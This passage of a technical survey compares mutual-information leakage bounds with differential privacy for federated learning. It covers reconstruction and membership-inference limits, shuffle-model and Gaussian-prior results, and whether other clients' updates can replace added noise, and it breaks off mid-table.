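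These errors show only that one particular attack got worse, while the theorem gives an error floor that holds for every attack. Over a run of this length, however, that floor falls almost to zero. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a single step at $\kappa=50$ multiplies the floor by $e^{-100/3072}$, or 0.97. The factor falls below 1% after 142 steps, and after 10,000 it is about $10^{-141}$. If the client drew the noise once and trained on the same noisy images throughout, the data-processing inequality would cap the leakage about an image at $\kappa$ for the entire run, and the floor would stay at its single-step value.

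The floor also depends on $h(X)$, which Tan and colleagues treat as a constant and do not estimate. It is hard to estimate for images. Stored pixels also take only finitely many values, so their differential entropy is minus infinity and the floor is zero. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, solve this problem by adding a little Gaussian noise to the image within the proof and subtracting the noise's exact contribution at the end. They estimate the entropy from sample images with a stated confidence. To keep the bound useful for large images, they rotate each image mathematically, cut it into small blocks and apply the bound to each block.

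Their attacker knows every other training record and sees every noisy step of a DP-SGD run. On four image datasets at $\epsilon=8$, the attacker's root-mean-square pixel error is at least 68% to 75% of the error from guessing the average image, depending on the dataset. For CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, the lower bound is still 51% at $\epsilon=16$, where the model is one percentage point less accurate than without privacy protection. Most of the known looseness in the bound comes from counting the full leakage against every block, although the blocks share it.

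The floor is an average over records, so the theorem does not rule out smaller errors on individual records. In Bourne and Allison's experiments, the attack reconstructed some images with less error than the floor.

### The same sum, two different claims

For the sum of 100 Gaussian updates with $d^*=1{,}000$, the reconstruction bound is exact. The leakage is $\frac{d^*}{2}\ln\frac{N}{N-1}$, so

$$e^{-2b/d^*}=\frac{N-1}{N}=0.99.$$

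Even the best attacker's squared error is 99% of what it would be without the sum, in every direction in which the updates vary. This strongly supports the claim that the server can't reconstruct a client's update from the sum.

Now suppose the observer has two candidates, $x$ and $x'$, and knows that one of them is client $i$'s update. They could come from two versions of a dataset, or from two people who might own the phone. The observer subtracts each candidate from the sum and checks which remainder looks more like the sum of 99 ordinary updates. How well this works depends on the distance between the candidates, measured against the variation that masks them:

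$$\Delta^2=\frac{(x-x')^{\top}K^{-1}(x-x')}{N-1},$$

where $K$ is the covariance matrix of one update. For two independent draws from the same distribution, the numerator is about $2d^*$, since each direction contributes 2 on average. Here $\Delta^2$ is about $2000/99$, or 20.2. The best test between two Gaussians with the same covariance is right with probability $\Phi(\Delta/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With $\Delta/2=2.25$, the observer is right about 98.8% of the time.

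Both results are correct because the tasks use the evidence differently. Each direction of the sum contains too little information about the client to estimate the update in that direction, but an observer with two complete candidate updates can add up the evidence from all 1,000 directions.

The leakage bound gives no protection against this observer. Choosing between two candidates requires at most 0.693 nats, and the sum leaks 5.0 nats. The example claim for 100 phones, which allowed 18.3 bits when only 40 honest phones remained, has the same weakness. Reconstruction error stays above 97.5% of the prior variance, but the observer can still choose correctly between two candidates 99.98% of the time.

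### The condition for membership claims

Membership inference is a similar test. Suppose the observer has a candidate update that is equally likely to be client $i$'s own or a fresh draw from the same distribution, and has to decide which. In the first case the candidate and the sum have their true joint distribution, and in the second they are independent. The divergence between the two cases is therefore the leakage itself. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability that the observer answers "yes" differs between them by at most $\sqrt{b/2}$, so the observer's accuracy is at most

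$$\frac12+\frac12\sqrt{\frac b2}.$$

The observer's edge is at most half as large as for a yes/no secret, because the observer has one candidate to test instead of two. This cap, like the one for two candidates, gives no useful limit once $b$ reaches a few nats.

A membership claim therefore needs a total leakage well below one nat. For Gaussian updates the leakage in one round is about $d^*/(2N)$, so the condition is

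$$N\gg d^*.$$

After $T$ rounds with fresh data, the condition becomes $N\gg Td^*$. If the updates are not Gaussian, the correction term $Cd^*/((N-1)B)$ must also be small. Claims about reconstruction require only that the leakage per direction be small, and it is about $1/(2N)$ regardless of model size.

The table shows one round with $d^*=1{,}000$. The last column is the exact cap for a yes/no choice. This cap also holds on average over pairs of the true update and an independent draw.

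| Clients $N$ | Leakage, nats | Reconstruction error, share of prior variance | Accuracy between two typical candidates | Cap from the leakage bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.03 | 99% | 98.8% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 99.9% | 76.0% | 95.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.050 | 99.99% | 58.8% | 65.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.0050 | 99.999% | 52.8% | 55.0% |

Reconstruction looks nearly impossible in every row, but the two-candidate test weakens only when clients far outnumber directions. Reducing the leakage to 0.01 nats takes about 50 clients per direction in a single round, which could mean 1.6 million clients for the LoRA adapter with 32,768 parameters.

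FedAttr is much further from the condition, because the mask in its main experiment can have as little as 0.44 times the variance of the update it hides. Even if an observer saw only one averaged estimate, the bound would guarantee only that the reconstruction error is at least 31% of the prior variance. With updates that vary in thousands or millions of directions, that observer could tell any two typical candidates apart almost without error.

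*A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Dagan, 2026) explains why ruling out membership inference is generally a stronger claim than ruling out reconstruction. An attacker who reconstructs a training record has shown that it was in the training data, but an attacker who can recognise a record usually cannot reconstruct it.

### Unusual clients

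The condition $N\gg d^*$ protects typical clients. *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?* (Azize and Basu, 2024) studies the best membership test for a given record when the release is the exact mean of $n$ records. It assumes that coordinates are independent and that their number grows in proportion to $n$. The test's strength then depends on a single score, which is the record's squared distance from the population mean divided by $n$, with each coordinate measured in standard deviations. For a typical record with $d$ coordinates, the score is about $d/n$.

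With 1,000 coordinates and 10,000 records, the typical score is 0.1, and the best test is right 56% of the time. A record five times as far from the mean has a score of 2.5, and the test is right 79% of the time. If such records are rare, they hardly change the average leakage, so a claim about every client needs a limit, such as clipping, on how far an update can lie from the mean.

### The condition in genetics

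The same condition applies to the gene frequencies that genetic studies used to publish. Visscher and Hill (2009), in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, consider an observer who has a person's genome and the average frequencies of $m$ independent gene variants among $N$ people. The observer divides the probability of the data if the person was in the sample by their probability if the person was not. For someone who was in the sample, the logarithm of this ratio averages about $m/(2N)$. This is the formula for the leakage from a Gaussian sum, with variants in place of directions. The agreement is expected, since mutual information is the average of this log-ratio.

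Detecting 80% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of other people requires about six variants per person in the sample. Detecting 99% with one false alarm in a million requires about 50 per person. In simulations with 50,000 variants and a false-alarm rate of about 5%, the test found every member of a sample of 1,000 people and 71% of the members of a sample of 10,000.

The observer also needs to know how common each variant is in the population. When the observer estimated this from a reference sample of 10,000 people, the detection rate for the larger study fell from 71% to 48%, and with a sample of 100 it fell to 8%. The leakage bound assumes an attacker who knows the distribution exactly, so attackers who know less may do much worse than the bound allows. A privacy claim should not rely on attackers lacking this knowledge, because reference data tend to become easier to get over time.

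A study that cannot recruit more people can publish fewer numbers instead. *A Prospective Analysis of Genetic Variants Associated with Human Lifespan* (2019), which used data from customers of the genealogy company Ancestry, released summary statistics for only some of the variants it analysed. It cites the ratio of published variants to participants as the main factor in whether someone can be identified. Similarly, a federated learning system can train fewer parameters, which lowers the upper limit on $d^*$ and therefore the number of clients that a membership claim requires.

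## Convert between a mutual-information bound and differential privacy

Guo and colleagues capped attribute inference by converting a DP guarantee into a leakage bound. Converting a leakage bound into a DP guarantee is harder. MI-DP links the two kinds of guarantee because it measures leakage in nats but must hold for every prior. Cuff and Yu prove that DP with $\delta=0$ implies MI-DP, and that MI-DP implies DP with a positive $\delta$. How useful these implications are depends on the constants.

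### From DP to a leakage cap

Suppose a release satisfies DP with parameter $\epsilon$ and $\delta=0$. Let $P$ and $Q$ be its distributions for two datasets that differ in one entry, and let $r$ be the ratio of an outcome's probability under $P$ to its probability under $Q$. DP keeps $r$ between $e^{-\epsilon}$ and $e^{\epsilon}$. The divergence $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ is the average of $\ln r$ under $P$, which equals the average of $r\ln r$ under $Q$. Under $Q$, $r$ averages 1. Since $r\ln r$ is convex, the divergence is largest when $r$ takes only its two extreme values, so

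$$D(P\,\|\,Q)\le\epsilon\tanh(\epsilon/2).$$

Suppose everyone else's entries are fixed. To an observer who does not know entry $E_i$, the release follows a mixture of its distributions for all possible values of $E_i$. The leakage is the average divergence of the true distribution from this mixture. Divergence is convex in its second argument, so the divergence from a mixture is at most the average divergence from its parts. Each part is the release's distribution on a dataset that differs from the true one in at most one entry, so the leakage is at most $\epsilon\tanh(\epsilon/2)$ nats under every prior.

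For the noisy mean of 100 entries with $\epsilon=0.1$, this bound is 0.005 nats, or 0.007 bits. The simpler bound of $\epsilon$ nats gave 0.144 bits.

The limit on the divergence is exact, but the cap on leakage it gives is loose, because a mixture is closer to its parts than the parts are to each other. Applying the argument about $r$ directly to the mixture shows that the largest possible leakage is $m-1-\ln m$ nats, where $m=\epsilon/(1-e^{-\epsilon})$. For small $\epsilon$ this is about $\epsilon^2/8$, a quarter of the cap from Cuff and Yu. All figures in the table are in nats.

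| $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon\tanh(\epsilon/2)$ | Largest possible leakage | Largest for a yes/no entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.123 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 2.72 | 1.01 | 0.502 |
| 8 | 7.99 | 4.92 | 0.690 |

At $\epsilon=8$, DP allows a release to reveal almost all of the 0.693 nats in a yes/no entry.

### From a leakage cap to DP

Now suppose a release satisfies MI-DP with a cap of $b$ nats. Take any two datasets that differ in one entry, and choose a prior that gives each of them probability 1/2. This fixes everything except that entry, so the leakage about it is

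$$\tfrac12D(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12D(Q\,\|\,M)\le b,\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

Let $t$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any event. Then the largest difference is $t/2$ between $P$ and $M$, and also between $Q$ and $M$. By Pinsker's inequality, each divergence is at least $2(t/2)^2=t^2/2$. Therefore $t\le\sqrt{2b}$, which is DP with $\epsilon=0$ and $\delta=\sqrt{2b}$.

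Because of the square root, a small $\delta$ requires a much smaller cap. For example, a $\delta$ of 0.00001 requires a cap of $5\times10^{-11}$ nats. Cuff and Yu also give the tightest possible version, which is nearly the same for small $b$.

Requiring $\epsilon=0$ is much of the reason the mutual-information cap must be so small. Cuff and Yu mention a fuller conversion that allows a positive $\epsilon$ but consider it too unwieldy to write out. Solving it numerically for $\epsilon=1$ and small $b$ gives $\delta\approx3.3b$, so $\delta=0.00001$ needs a cap of about $3\times10^{-6}$ nats. A larger $\epsilon$ helps little, because the guaranteed $\delta$ never falls below about $2.7b$.

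No positive cap on leakage guarantees DP with $\delta=0$. Alvim and colleagues show this with an example. In its extreme case, the released value is chosen at random from all values except the true one. With 1,000 possible values, the release leaks at most 0.001 nats under any prior. But the probability of releasing the true value is zero, so no finite $\epsilon$ satisfies DP with $\delta=0$.

Converting a differential privacy guarantee to a mutual-information bound and back weakens it. DP with $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$ gives a mutual-information bound of 0.005 nats, and converting that bound back gives $\epsilon=0$ and $\delta=0.1$. The resulting guarantee allows a release that publishes a person's record one time in ten, whereas the original rules out any release that has a positive chance of exposing someone's record with certainty.

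### When DP does not cap leakage

DP with a positive $\delta$ implies MI-DP only if the entries or the releases have finitely many possible values. If $\epsilon=0$, Cuff and Yu prove that the leakage about an entry is at most

$$2h_2(\delta)+2\delta\ln k$$

nats, where $h_2$ is the entropy of a yes/no variable. The number $k$ is either the number of possible releases or one more than the number of possible values of an entry, whichever is smaller.

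Their example is an erasure channel, which reports an entry exactly with probability $\delta$ and otherwise reports a blank. For a random 64-bit entry and $\delta=0.00001$, the channel leaks 0.00064 bits, while the formula allows up to 0.0016. If the entry is instead a real number drawn from a continuous distribution, the channel leaks infinitely many bits with the same $\delta$.

The formula is of little use at common DP parameters. Applying it with $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.00001$ requires first converting to $\epsilon=0$, which raises $\delta$ to 0.46. Even the tighter version in the proof then guarantees only that a release reveals at most 42 of the 64 bits.

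Whether $\delta$ is zero matters more for the whole database than for a single entry. With $\delta=0$, the release reveals at most $n\epsilon$ nats about all $n$ entries together. *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (De, 2011) shows that no useful bound of this kind holds for positive $\delta$, even if $\delta$ shrinks almost exponentially with $n$.

### Concentrated DP

Many private training methods add Gaussian noise, which never satisfies DP with $\delta=0$. Zero-concentrated DP, a variant introduced by Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke, suits such methods better. Its parameter $\rho$ limits the divergence between $P$ and $Q$, together with a family of stricter divergences that give more weight to rare, revealing outcomes. If changing one entry moves a statistic by at most $\Delta$, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, then

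$$\rho=\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

This is also the divergence between two Gaussians whose means are $\Delta$ apart. So $\rho$ is itself an upper bound on the leakage in nats, by the argument about mixtures.

Suppose each client clips its update to length 1 and the noise has standard deviation 10. Replacing one update moves the sum by at most 2, so $\rho=0.02$, and the noisy sum leaks at most 0.02 nats about any client's update, whatever the other clients hold. The standard conversion, $\epsilon=\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\ln(1/\delta)}$, gives $\epsilon=0.98$ at $\delta=0.00001$.

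An MI-DP cap of 0.02 nats alone would guarantee only $\delta\approx0.06$ at $\epsilon=1$. The parameter $\rho$ gives a much stronger guarantee because it also controls rare outcomes, whereas a leakage cap limits only an average. Anyone who adds Gaussian noise should therefore keep $\rho$ and derive both the leakage and the DP parameters from it, since the same DP parameters cannot be recovered from the leakage figure alone.

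### Groups and whole datasets

The guarantee of DP with $\delta=0$ extends to datasets that differ in $k$ entries, with $k\epsilon$ in place of $\epsilon$. For the Gaussian mechanism, $\rho$ becomes $k^2\rho$. MI-DP has no such rule. In the earlier example of two equal entries, a tiny cap for each entry allowed infinite leakage about the pair.

With finitely many values, Cuff and Yu get a limit for groups by converting MI-DP to DP, applying DP's group rule, and converting back. For two 64-bit entries, each capped at $10^{-6}$ nats, the limit for the pair is 0.54 nats, about half a million times the cap for one entry.

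Cuff and Yu suggest that the gap may be an advantage, because the group rule for DP also limits how useful a release can be. With ten entries and $\epsilon=0.01$, a release can reveal at most 0.01 nats about the entire database, including the general patterns that analysts want to learn. MI-DP does not impose this limit. But a claim about a household, or a client with several protected records, needs a guarantee derived for that group.

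For large datasets, the limit of $n\epsilon$ nats is often much too high. *On the Generalization Error of Differentially Private Algorithms via Typicality* (Liu, Shiu and colleagues, 2026) lowers it for algorithms that ignore the order of the records. Such an algorithm depends only on how many records have each value. With 1,000 yes/no records there are 1,001 possible counts, so even without DP it reveals at most $\ln 1001$, or 6.9 nats.

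To make use of DP as well, they divide the range of possible counts into $t$ blocks and pick a representative dataset in each. Specifying a block takes at most $\ln t$ nats, and within a block DP limits how far the release's distribution can differ from that of the representative. For yes/no records, the total is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon n}{t}+\ln t$$

nats, less a small correction. With $n=1{,}000$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $t=100$, this is 5.6 nats, compared with 100 from the group rule. If the records are independent draws from one distribution, most datasets have counts close to the expected ones. Covering mainly these typical datasets reduces the bound to about 4.2 nats.

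These results serve mainly to limit overfitting, since an algorithm that reveals little about its training data cannot fit that data too closely. In this example, they don't tighten the bound for an individual. Dividing 4.2 nats equally among 1,000 independent records gives 0.0042 nats each, but DP with $\epsilon=0.1$ already limits the leakage about every record to 0.0012 nats.

### Name and shame

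Small leakage can be compatible with serious harm. Suppose each of 10,000 people has a 20-bit record, and a mechanism picks one person at random and publishes their name and full record. Every run exposes someone completely, but the release reveals at most $20/10{,}000=0.002$ bits about each person, on average. This bound holds for every prior and even if the observer knows all the other records, so the mechanism satisfies MI-DP with a cap of 0.002 bits.

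Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier*, analyse a mechanism that publishes each record independently with probability $p$. If a record has entropy $H$, the leakage is $pH$, so a small enough $p$ meets any positive leakage budget. With 10,000 people and $p=0.001$, each release would still publish ten people's records on average.

If a mechanism publishes a person's record with probability $p$, DP requires $\delta\ge p$, however large $\epsilon$ is, because the probability of publishing that exact record falls from $p$ to zero when the record in the dataset is different. Analysts therefore want $\delta$ to be far below $1/n$, since $\delta=1/n$ permits publishing one randomly chosen person's record.

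A leakage cap has to be similarly small. A mechanism that names one of $n$ people and publishes that person's yes/no answer leaks up to $0.69/n$ nats about each person, so only a cap below that level can rule it out. For 10,000 people, the cap would have to be below 0.00007 nats.

### Shuffled reports

In the shuffle model, each person sends one report to a trusted shuffler, which publishes all the reports in random order. *Mutual Information Bounds in the Shuffle Model* (Su, Cheng and Wang, 2025) calculates the leakage with and without random errors in the reports.

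If $n$ people send their true values, drawn independently from one distribution with $m$ possible values, the shuffled list reveals about

$$\frac{m-1}{2n}$$

nats about each person when $n$ is large. This matches the $d^*/(2N)$ for a sum of Gaussian updates, because a shuffled list shows only how often each value occurs, and these frequencies can vary in $m-1$ independent directions. But an observer who knows everyone else's values can still work out the last one.

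To protect against this observer, people must randomise their reports. If each report satisfies DP with parameter $\epsilon_0$ before shuffling, the leakage about one person's value to someone who knows all the others is at most

$$\frac{e^{\epsilon_0}-1}{2n}+O(n^{-3/2})$$

nats. The bound holds for every distribution of the data, so it is an MI-DP cap. With $\epsilon_0=1$ and 10,000 people, the first term is 0.00009 nats. Without shuffling, the leakage could be as high as 0.123. Su and colleagues do not give a numerical constant for the second term, which may depend on how people randomise their reports, so the formula is not yet a guarantee for a particular $n$.

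Even the first term, $0.86/n$, exceeds the $0.69/n$ that publishing someone's yes/no answer can leak. The leakage bound therefore doesn't rule out such a disclosure, although the $\epsilon_0$ guarantee of each report does, since shuffling cannot weaken that guarantee. A claim about shuffled reports should include the $\epsilon_0$ guarantee as well. Earlier work on the shuffle model also proves DP guarantees with $\epsilon$ far below $\epsilon_0$ without using mutual information.

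Shuffling does less to hide which report belongs to whom. If one person's unrandomised reports follow a distribution $P$ and everyone else's follow $Q$, the leakage about that report's position in the list tends to $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ and does not shrink as more people join. If the reports are randomised, this leakage is at most $2\epsilon_0$ nats.

### Why one prior is not enough

The proof that MI-DP implies DP uses a prior of its own choosing, which splits its probability equally between two datasets. A bound under some other prior says little about that pair. Suppose the assumed prior gives two values of an entry probability at least $p$ each, and the leakage is $b$ nats, both for a fixed set of other entries. The same argument then gives only

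$$t\le\sqrt{b/p}.$$

In the example of the disease that affects one person in 1,000, $b$ is 0.0079 nats and $p$ is 0.001. The square root is 2.8, so the bound does not restrict $t$. If the secret is a real-valued update, each value has probability zero, so no limit follows.

*On the Relation Between Identifiability, Differential Privacy and Mutual-Information Privacy* (Wang, Ying and Zhang, 2014) defines mutual-information privacy as a cap on the leakage about the whole database. Cuff and Yu criticise this definition for not taking the maximum over all distributions of the data. Nuradha and Goldfeld (2023), in *Pufferfish Privacy*, extend Cuff and Yu's approach to a more flexible framework that lets the designer specify the secrets and build knowledge about the data into the definition. The framework then measures leakage given the public information.

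Steinke and Ullman (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy*, argue that a prior in a privacy definition is an assumption about the attacker as well as the data. An assumption that is harmless in a statistical analysis can be dangerous in a privacy definition. For instance, an analyst may treat measurements from two test centres as Gaussian, although one centre rounds to whole numbers and the other to two decimal places. The rounding hardly affects the estimated mean, but the mean's decimals may reveal that someone in the data went to the second centre.

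Privacy can fail even if the assumption about the data is exactly right. In another of their examples, each person has $d$ features and a secret label, all independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. An analyst chooses a weight for each feature. The system multiplies each person's weighted sum of features by their label and publishes the total over everyone.

Suppose a dataset has 100 people with 10,000 features each. If the analyst chooses weights of $+1$ and $-1$ without looking at the data, one person typically contributes about 100 to a total that varies by about 1,000, so the total reveals little about that person's label. But an attacker who knows one person's features can use them as the weights. That person then contributes exactly $+10{,}000$ or $-10{,}000$, depending on the label, while everyone else together adds only about 1,000 in either direction, so the total reveals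 the label almost with certainty. To account for this attack, a leakage bound would have to condition on what the attacker knew when choosing the weights.

### The case for average bounds

Zhang and Vorobeychik reply that the two kinds of guarantee are complementary and neither dominates. An average bound measures how much a release helps an attacker with a given prior. It can take into account the randomness already present in the data, so it may require less added noise than DP, or none.

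For example, if a million people vote independently in a referendum and each is equally likely to vote yes or no, the exact result reveals about $5\times10^{-7}$ nats about each vote. Publishing the result violates DP for every $\delta$ below 1, yet few voters would consider it a breach of privacy. *Differential privacy with partial knowledge* (2019) proves that exact counts can satisfy a variant of DP if the attacker is uncertain enough about the rest of the data.

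To compare the two kinds of guarantee fairly, Zhang and Vorobeychik match them by the success they allow in membership inference. For a record that is equally likely to be in or out of the data, DP limits the attacker's accuracy to

$$1-\frac{1-\delta}{1+e^{\epsilon}}.$$

A leakage of 0.01 nats about membership caps an attacker's overall accuracy at guessing membership at 57.1%, the same cap as DP with $\epsilon=0.28$ and $\delta=0$. Unlike the mutual-information bound, the DP guarantee also limits how confident the attacker can be about each person.

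An average bound is appropriate when the randomness is real, the attacker cannot know much more than the prior reflects, and a rare full disclosure would be tolerable. Whether such a disclosure is tolerable is a judgement about harm and cannot be calculated with a conversion formula.

### Maximal and pointwise leakage

Some measures of leakage keep the prior but give more weight to bad outcomes. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which a release can multiply an attacker's chance of guessing a secret in one try. For finitely many values it equals

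$$\log\sum_y\max_x\Pr(Y=y\mid X=x).$$

For the total of three fair coin tosses, the sum is 1.5, the factor by which seeing the total raises the chance of guessing one toss (from 50% to 75%). The maximal leakage is log₂ 1.5, or 0.585 bits, while the mutual information is 0.311 bits. Maximal leakage is never below the mutual information, and it depends on the secret's prior only through which values are possible.

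The pointwise maximal leakage of a particular release $y$ is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing $y$ raises the probability of any value of the secret. A total of 3 raises the probability that a given person tossed heads from 1/2 to 1, so its pointwise leakage is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. A total of 2 raises that probability from 1/2 to 2/3, so its pointwise leakage is $\log_2(4/3) \approx 0.415$ bits.

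The three measures differ far more for the name-and-shame mechanism, so reporting all three makes its danger clear. With 10,000 people and random 20-bit records, the mutual information about a given person is 0.002 bits and the maximal leakage is 6.7 bits. The pointwise leakage is 20 bits if the mechanism publishes that person's record.

### An exact equivalence for Gaussian data

In general, a small average does not limit the pointwise leakage of unlucky releases. For Gaussian data it does. Liu, Kawano and Cao (2025), in *Privacy protection under the exposure of systems' prior information*, call a secret $(\epsilon,\delta)$-private if the pointwise leakage is at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. They prove that, if secret and release are jointly Gaussian, this holds exactly when

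$$I(X;Y)+\tfrac12\,q_\ell(1-\delta)\le\epsilon.$$

Here $\ell$ is the rank of the covariance between the secret $X$ and the release $Y$, and $q_\ell(1-\delta)$ is the $(1-\delta)$-quantile of the sum of $\ell$ squared independent standard Gaussians. The pointwise leakage always equals the mutual information plus half of such a sum, so the condition is both necessary and sufficient.

The second term can be much larger than the first. Suppose 100 clients each send one Gaussian number with mean zero, and the server sees the sum. The leakage is 0.005 nats, but at $\delta=0.05$ the smallest possible $\epsilon$ is 1.93, which allows the probability density of some value to rise almost sevenfold. The density rises most at the value equal to the sum, which is what a client would have sent if the other 99 numbers had cancelled. This value is usually far outside the range a client would send, because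 the sum's standard deviation is ten times that of one number. With 1,000 directions, the leakage is 5.0 nats and the smallest $\epsilon$ is 542.

Adding clients reduces the first term but not the second. In one dimension, $\epsilon$ stays above 1.92 at $\delta=0.05$ for any number of clients, even though the sum becomes almost useless to an attacker as that number grows. A large $\epsilon$ here is weak evidence of privacy risk, because it may come from values that almost never occur.

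The equivalence holds only if the secret and the release are jointly Gaussian, with a known and correct prior and an invertible joint covariance matrix. The probability $1-\delta$ is an average over secrets drawn from that prior, so it need not hold for a client with an unusual update. The guarantee also differs from DP, although both have parameters called $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. Liu, Kawano and Cao convert it to DP for pairs of secrets within a fixed distance, when the release is a linear function of the secret plus Gaussian noise. The conversion depends on the prior's covariance and gives a weak DP guarantee if the secret hardly varies in some direction.

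*Design of Privacy-Preserving Estimators Under Prior Information Exposure* (Liu, Kawano and Cao, 2026) extends the condition to systems that change over time, such as a power line whose current partly reveals a household's electricity use. The system must be linear and stable with Gaussian noise, and must have settled into its long-run behaviour. The condition covers one released estimate at a time, though one can treat a series of estimates as a single long vector. The released estimate no longer needs an invertible covariance matrix, as long as the secret remains uncertain in every direction after the release.

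They also show that accuracy and privacy can conflict. The Kalman filter is the standard way to estimate a changing quantity from noisy measurements, and it has the smallest average squared error. If the secret is a linear function of the released quantity and nobody adds noise, the filter is also the least private of all stable linear estimators of the same form. In their one-dimensional example, its estimate reveals 0.78 nats about the current state, and the smallest $\epsilon$ at $\delta=0.05$ is 2.71. No other stable setting of the estimator gives a higher $\epsilon$. The power-line example does not meet the condition on the secret, because electricity use is not a function of the current alone, so a less accurate estimate of the current does not necessarily protect the household better.

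## Decide whether other clients' updates can replace added noise

Secure aggregation would avoid the accuracy loss from added noise if it satisfied DP on its own. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr) examines when it does. The guarantee protects single records, so the server should not be able to tell whether a client replaced one record with another. Because DP treats everyone's data as fixed, the other clients' updates can hide this change only through randomness in how clients compute them. In FedSGD, this randomness comes from sampling the records for each batch.

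### A direction that only one client uses

A counterexample from Elkordy and colleagues has four clients. In three of their updates, the last quarter of the entries is zero. The fourth client's entries in those positions are nonzero, so the server can read them directly from the sum. If replacing one of that client's records changes these entries, the server can tell the two datasets apart with certainty, so the sum does not satisfy differential privacy.

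The general condition concerns the span of the gradients, which is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding them. An update is a weighted sum of the gradients of the client's records, with random weights. If a new record's gradient lies outside the span of all the gradients already present, every sum that includes it also lies outside, so the old data could never have produced that sum. DP then fails for every finite $\epsilon$ unless $\delta$ is at least the probability that the client uses the record. A client that draws 32 of its 1,200 images in each round uses a given image in 2.7% of rounds, and 0.027 is thousands of times larger than a typical $\delta$.

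Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr point out that the malicious-server attack by Pasquini and colleagues works by putting the clients' updates in different spaces, which violates this condition.

Meeting the span condition does not guarantee DP. Suppose one client holds two records with gradients 1 and 2, another holds two with gradients 10 and 20, and each picks one record at random. The sum is 11, 12, 21 or 22. If the first client replaces the record with gradient 2 with one whose gradient is 3, the sum is 11, 13, 21 or 23. The new gradient is in the span of the others because it is a multiple of each, but half the time the sum is 13 or 23, which exposes the change. Ordinary batch sampling cannot provide DP without added noise, because fixed datasets allow only finitely many sums while a new record's gradient can take infinitely many values.

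### Gaussian weights

To get a positive result, Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr change how clients sample. Each client computes the gradients of all its $R$ records and clips each one to a length of at most $L$. It then weights each gradient by a Gaussian random number with mean $1/R$ and variance $1/(BR)$, which produces about as much variation as an ordinary batch of $B$ records. This makes the sum of the updates exactly Gaussian. Whether this counts as "without noise addition" is debatable, because the clients still draw Gaussian random numbers, although they multiply the gradients by them instead of adding them to the update.

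Let $\lambda_i$ be the average squared size of client $i$'s gradients in the direction where it is smallest. This is the smallest eigenvalue of the client's gradient covariance matrix, computed without subtracting the mean. If every $\lambda_i$ is positive, one round satisfies DP with

$$\epsilon=\left(\frac{2\alpha BL^2}{R^2}+\frac{\alpha L^2}{(\alpha-1)R}\right)\frac{1}{\sum_i\lambda_i-\alpha L^2/R}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha-1}.$$

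$\alpha$ can be any value above 1 that keeps the denominator $\sum_i\lambda_i-\alpha L^2/R$ positive, and the best value is the one that minimizes $\epsilon$. In the first brackets, the first term covers the shift in the client's average gradient when a record changes, and the second covers the change in the covariance. Since $\sum_i\lambda_i$ is in the denominator, $\epsilon$ falls as more clients join and as the weakest direction gets stronger.

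Suppose 100 clients hold 10,000 records each and train 1,000 parameters, with $B=32$ and $\delta=0.00001$. In the best case, the gradients all have length $L$ and spread equally over all directions, and the formula gives $\epsilon=0.03$ per round. If the weakest direction has a hundredth of an equal share, $\epsilon$ rises to 2.2. If it has a thousandth, no permitted $\alpha$ exists, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

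### Why large networks fail the condition

The squared length of a gradient is at most $L^2$ and is spread over $K$ parameters, so $\lambda_i$ is at most $L^2/K$. The denominator can then be positive only if $NR>\alpha K$, which means the $N$ clients together must have more records than the model has parameters. Overparameterised networks, which have more parameters than training records, cannot meet this condition.

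The assumption that every $\lambda_i$ is positive is stricter still, because it requires each client to hold at least $K$ records. The linear digit classifier in Elkordy and colleagues' experiments does not meet this requirement, since it has 7,850 parameters and each client holds only 1,200 images. This part of the assumption is stronger than the proof needs. Only the sum of the updates has to vary in every direction, and different clients can cover different directions.

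A second version of the theorem covers gradients confined to a smaller subspace, and replaces $\lambda_i$ with the smallest eigenvalue within that subspace. Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr consider this plausible for overparameterised networks, citing evidence that gradients settle into a tiny subspace during training. But such evidence usually means only that most of the gradient lies there, and the guarantee fails if a record's gradient has even a small component outside the subspace.

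To check the assumption, the server would have to collect the individual gradients and decompose their covariance, but secure aggregation is designed to keep the server from seeing those gradients. The check would also cover only the records that clients actually hold, while DP has to cover any record that could replace one of them. The resulting $\epsilon$ also depends on the private data, unlike an ordinary DP guarantee, which would hold even if all records were identical and the gradients spanned a single direction.

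A finite $\epsilon$ requires clipping to limit the effect of one record, but clipping also bounds every ordinary update. Other clients' clipped updates therefore cannot replace Gaussian noise, which is unbounded. Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr suggest combining clipped updates with bounded noise, or rounding the gradients and adding discrete noise.

### Water-filling

Their algorithm adds noise only where the natural variation is weak. Each client computes the covariance of its randomly weighted update and finds the variance in each principal direction. Where the variance is below a target $\sigma^2$, the client adds enough Gaussian noise to reach the target. The resulting $\epsilon$ depends on $N\sigma^2$ and no longer on the data's smallest eigenvalue.

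Suppose an update varies in four directions with variances 9, 4, 0.5 and 0, and the target variance is 1 in each direction. Water-filling adds 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, for a total of 1.5, while equal noise in every direction would add 4. However, the random weights contribute a total variance of 13.5. A client can avoid that variance by averaging all its gradients with equal weights.

| Method | Variance from random weights | Added noise | Total |
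|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian weights, equal noise | 13.5 | 4 | 17.5 |
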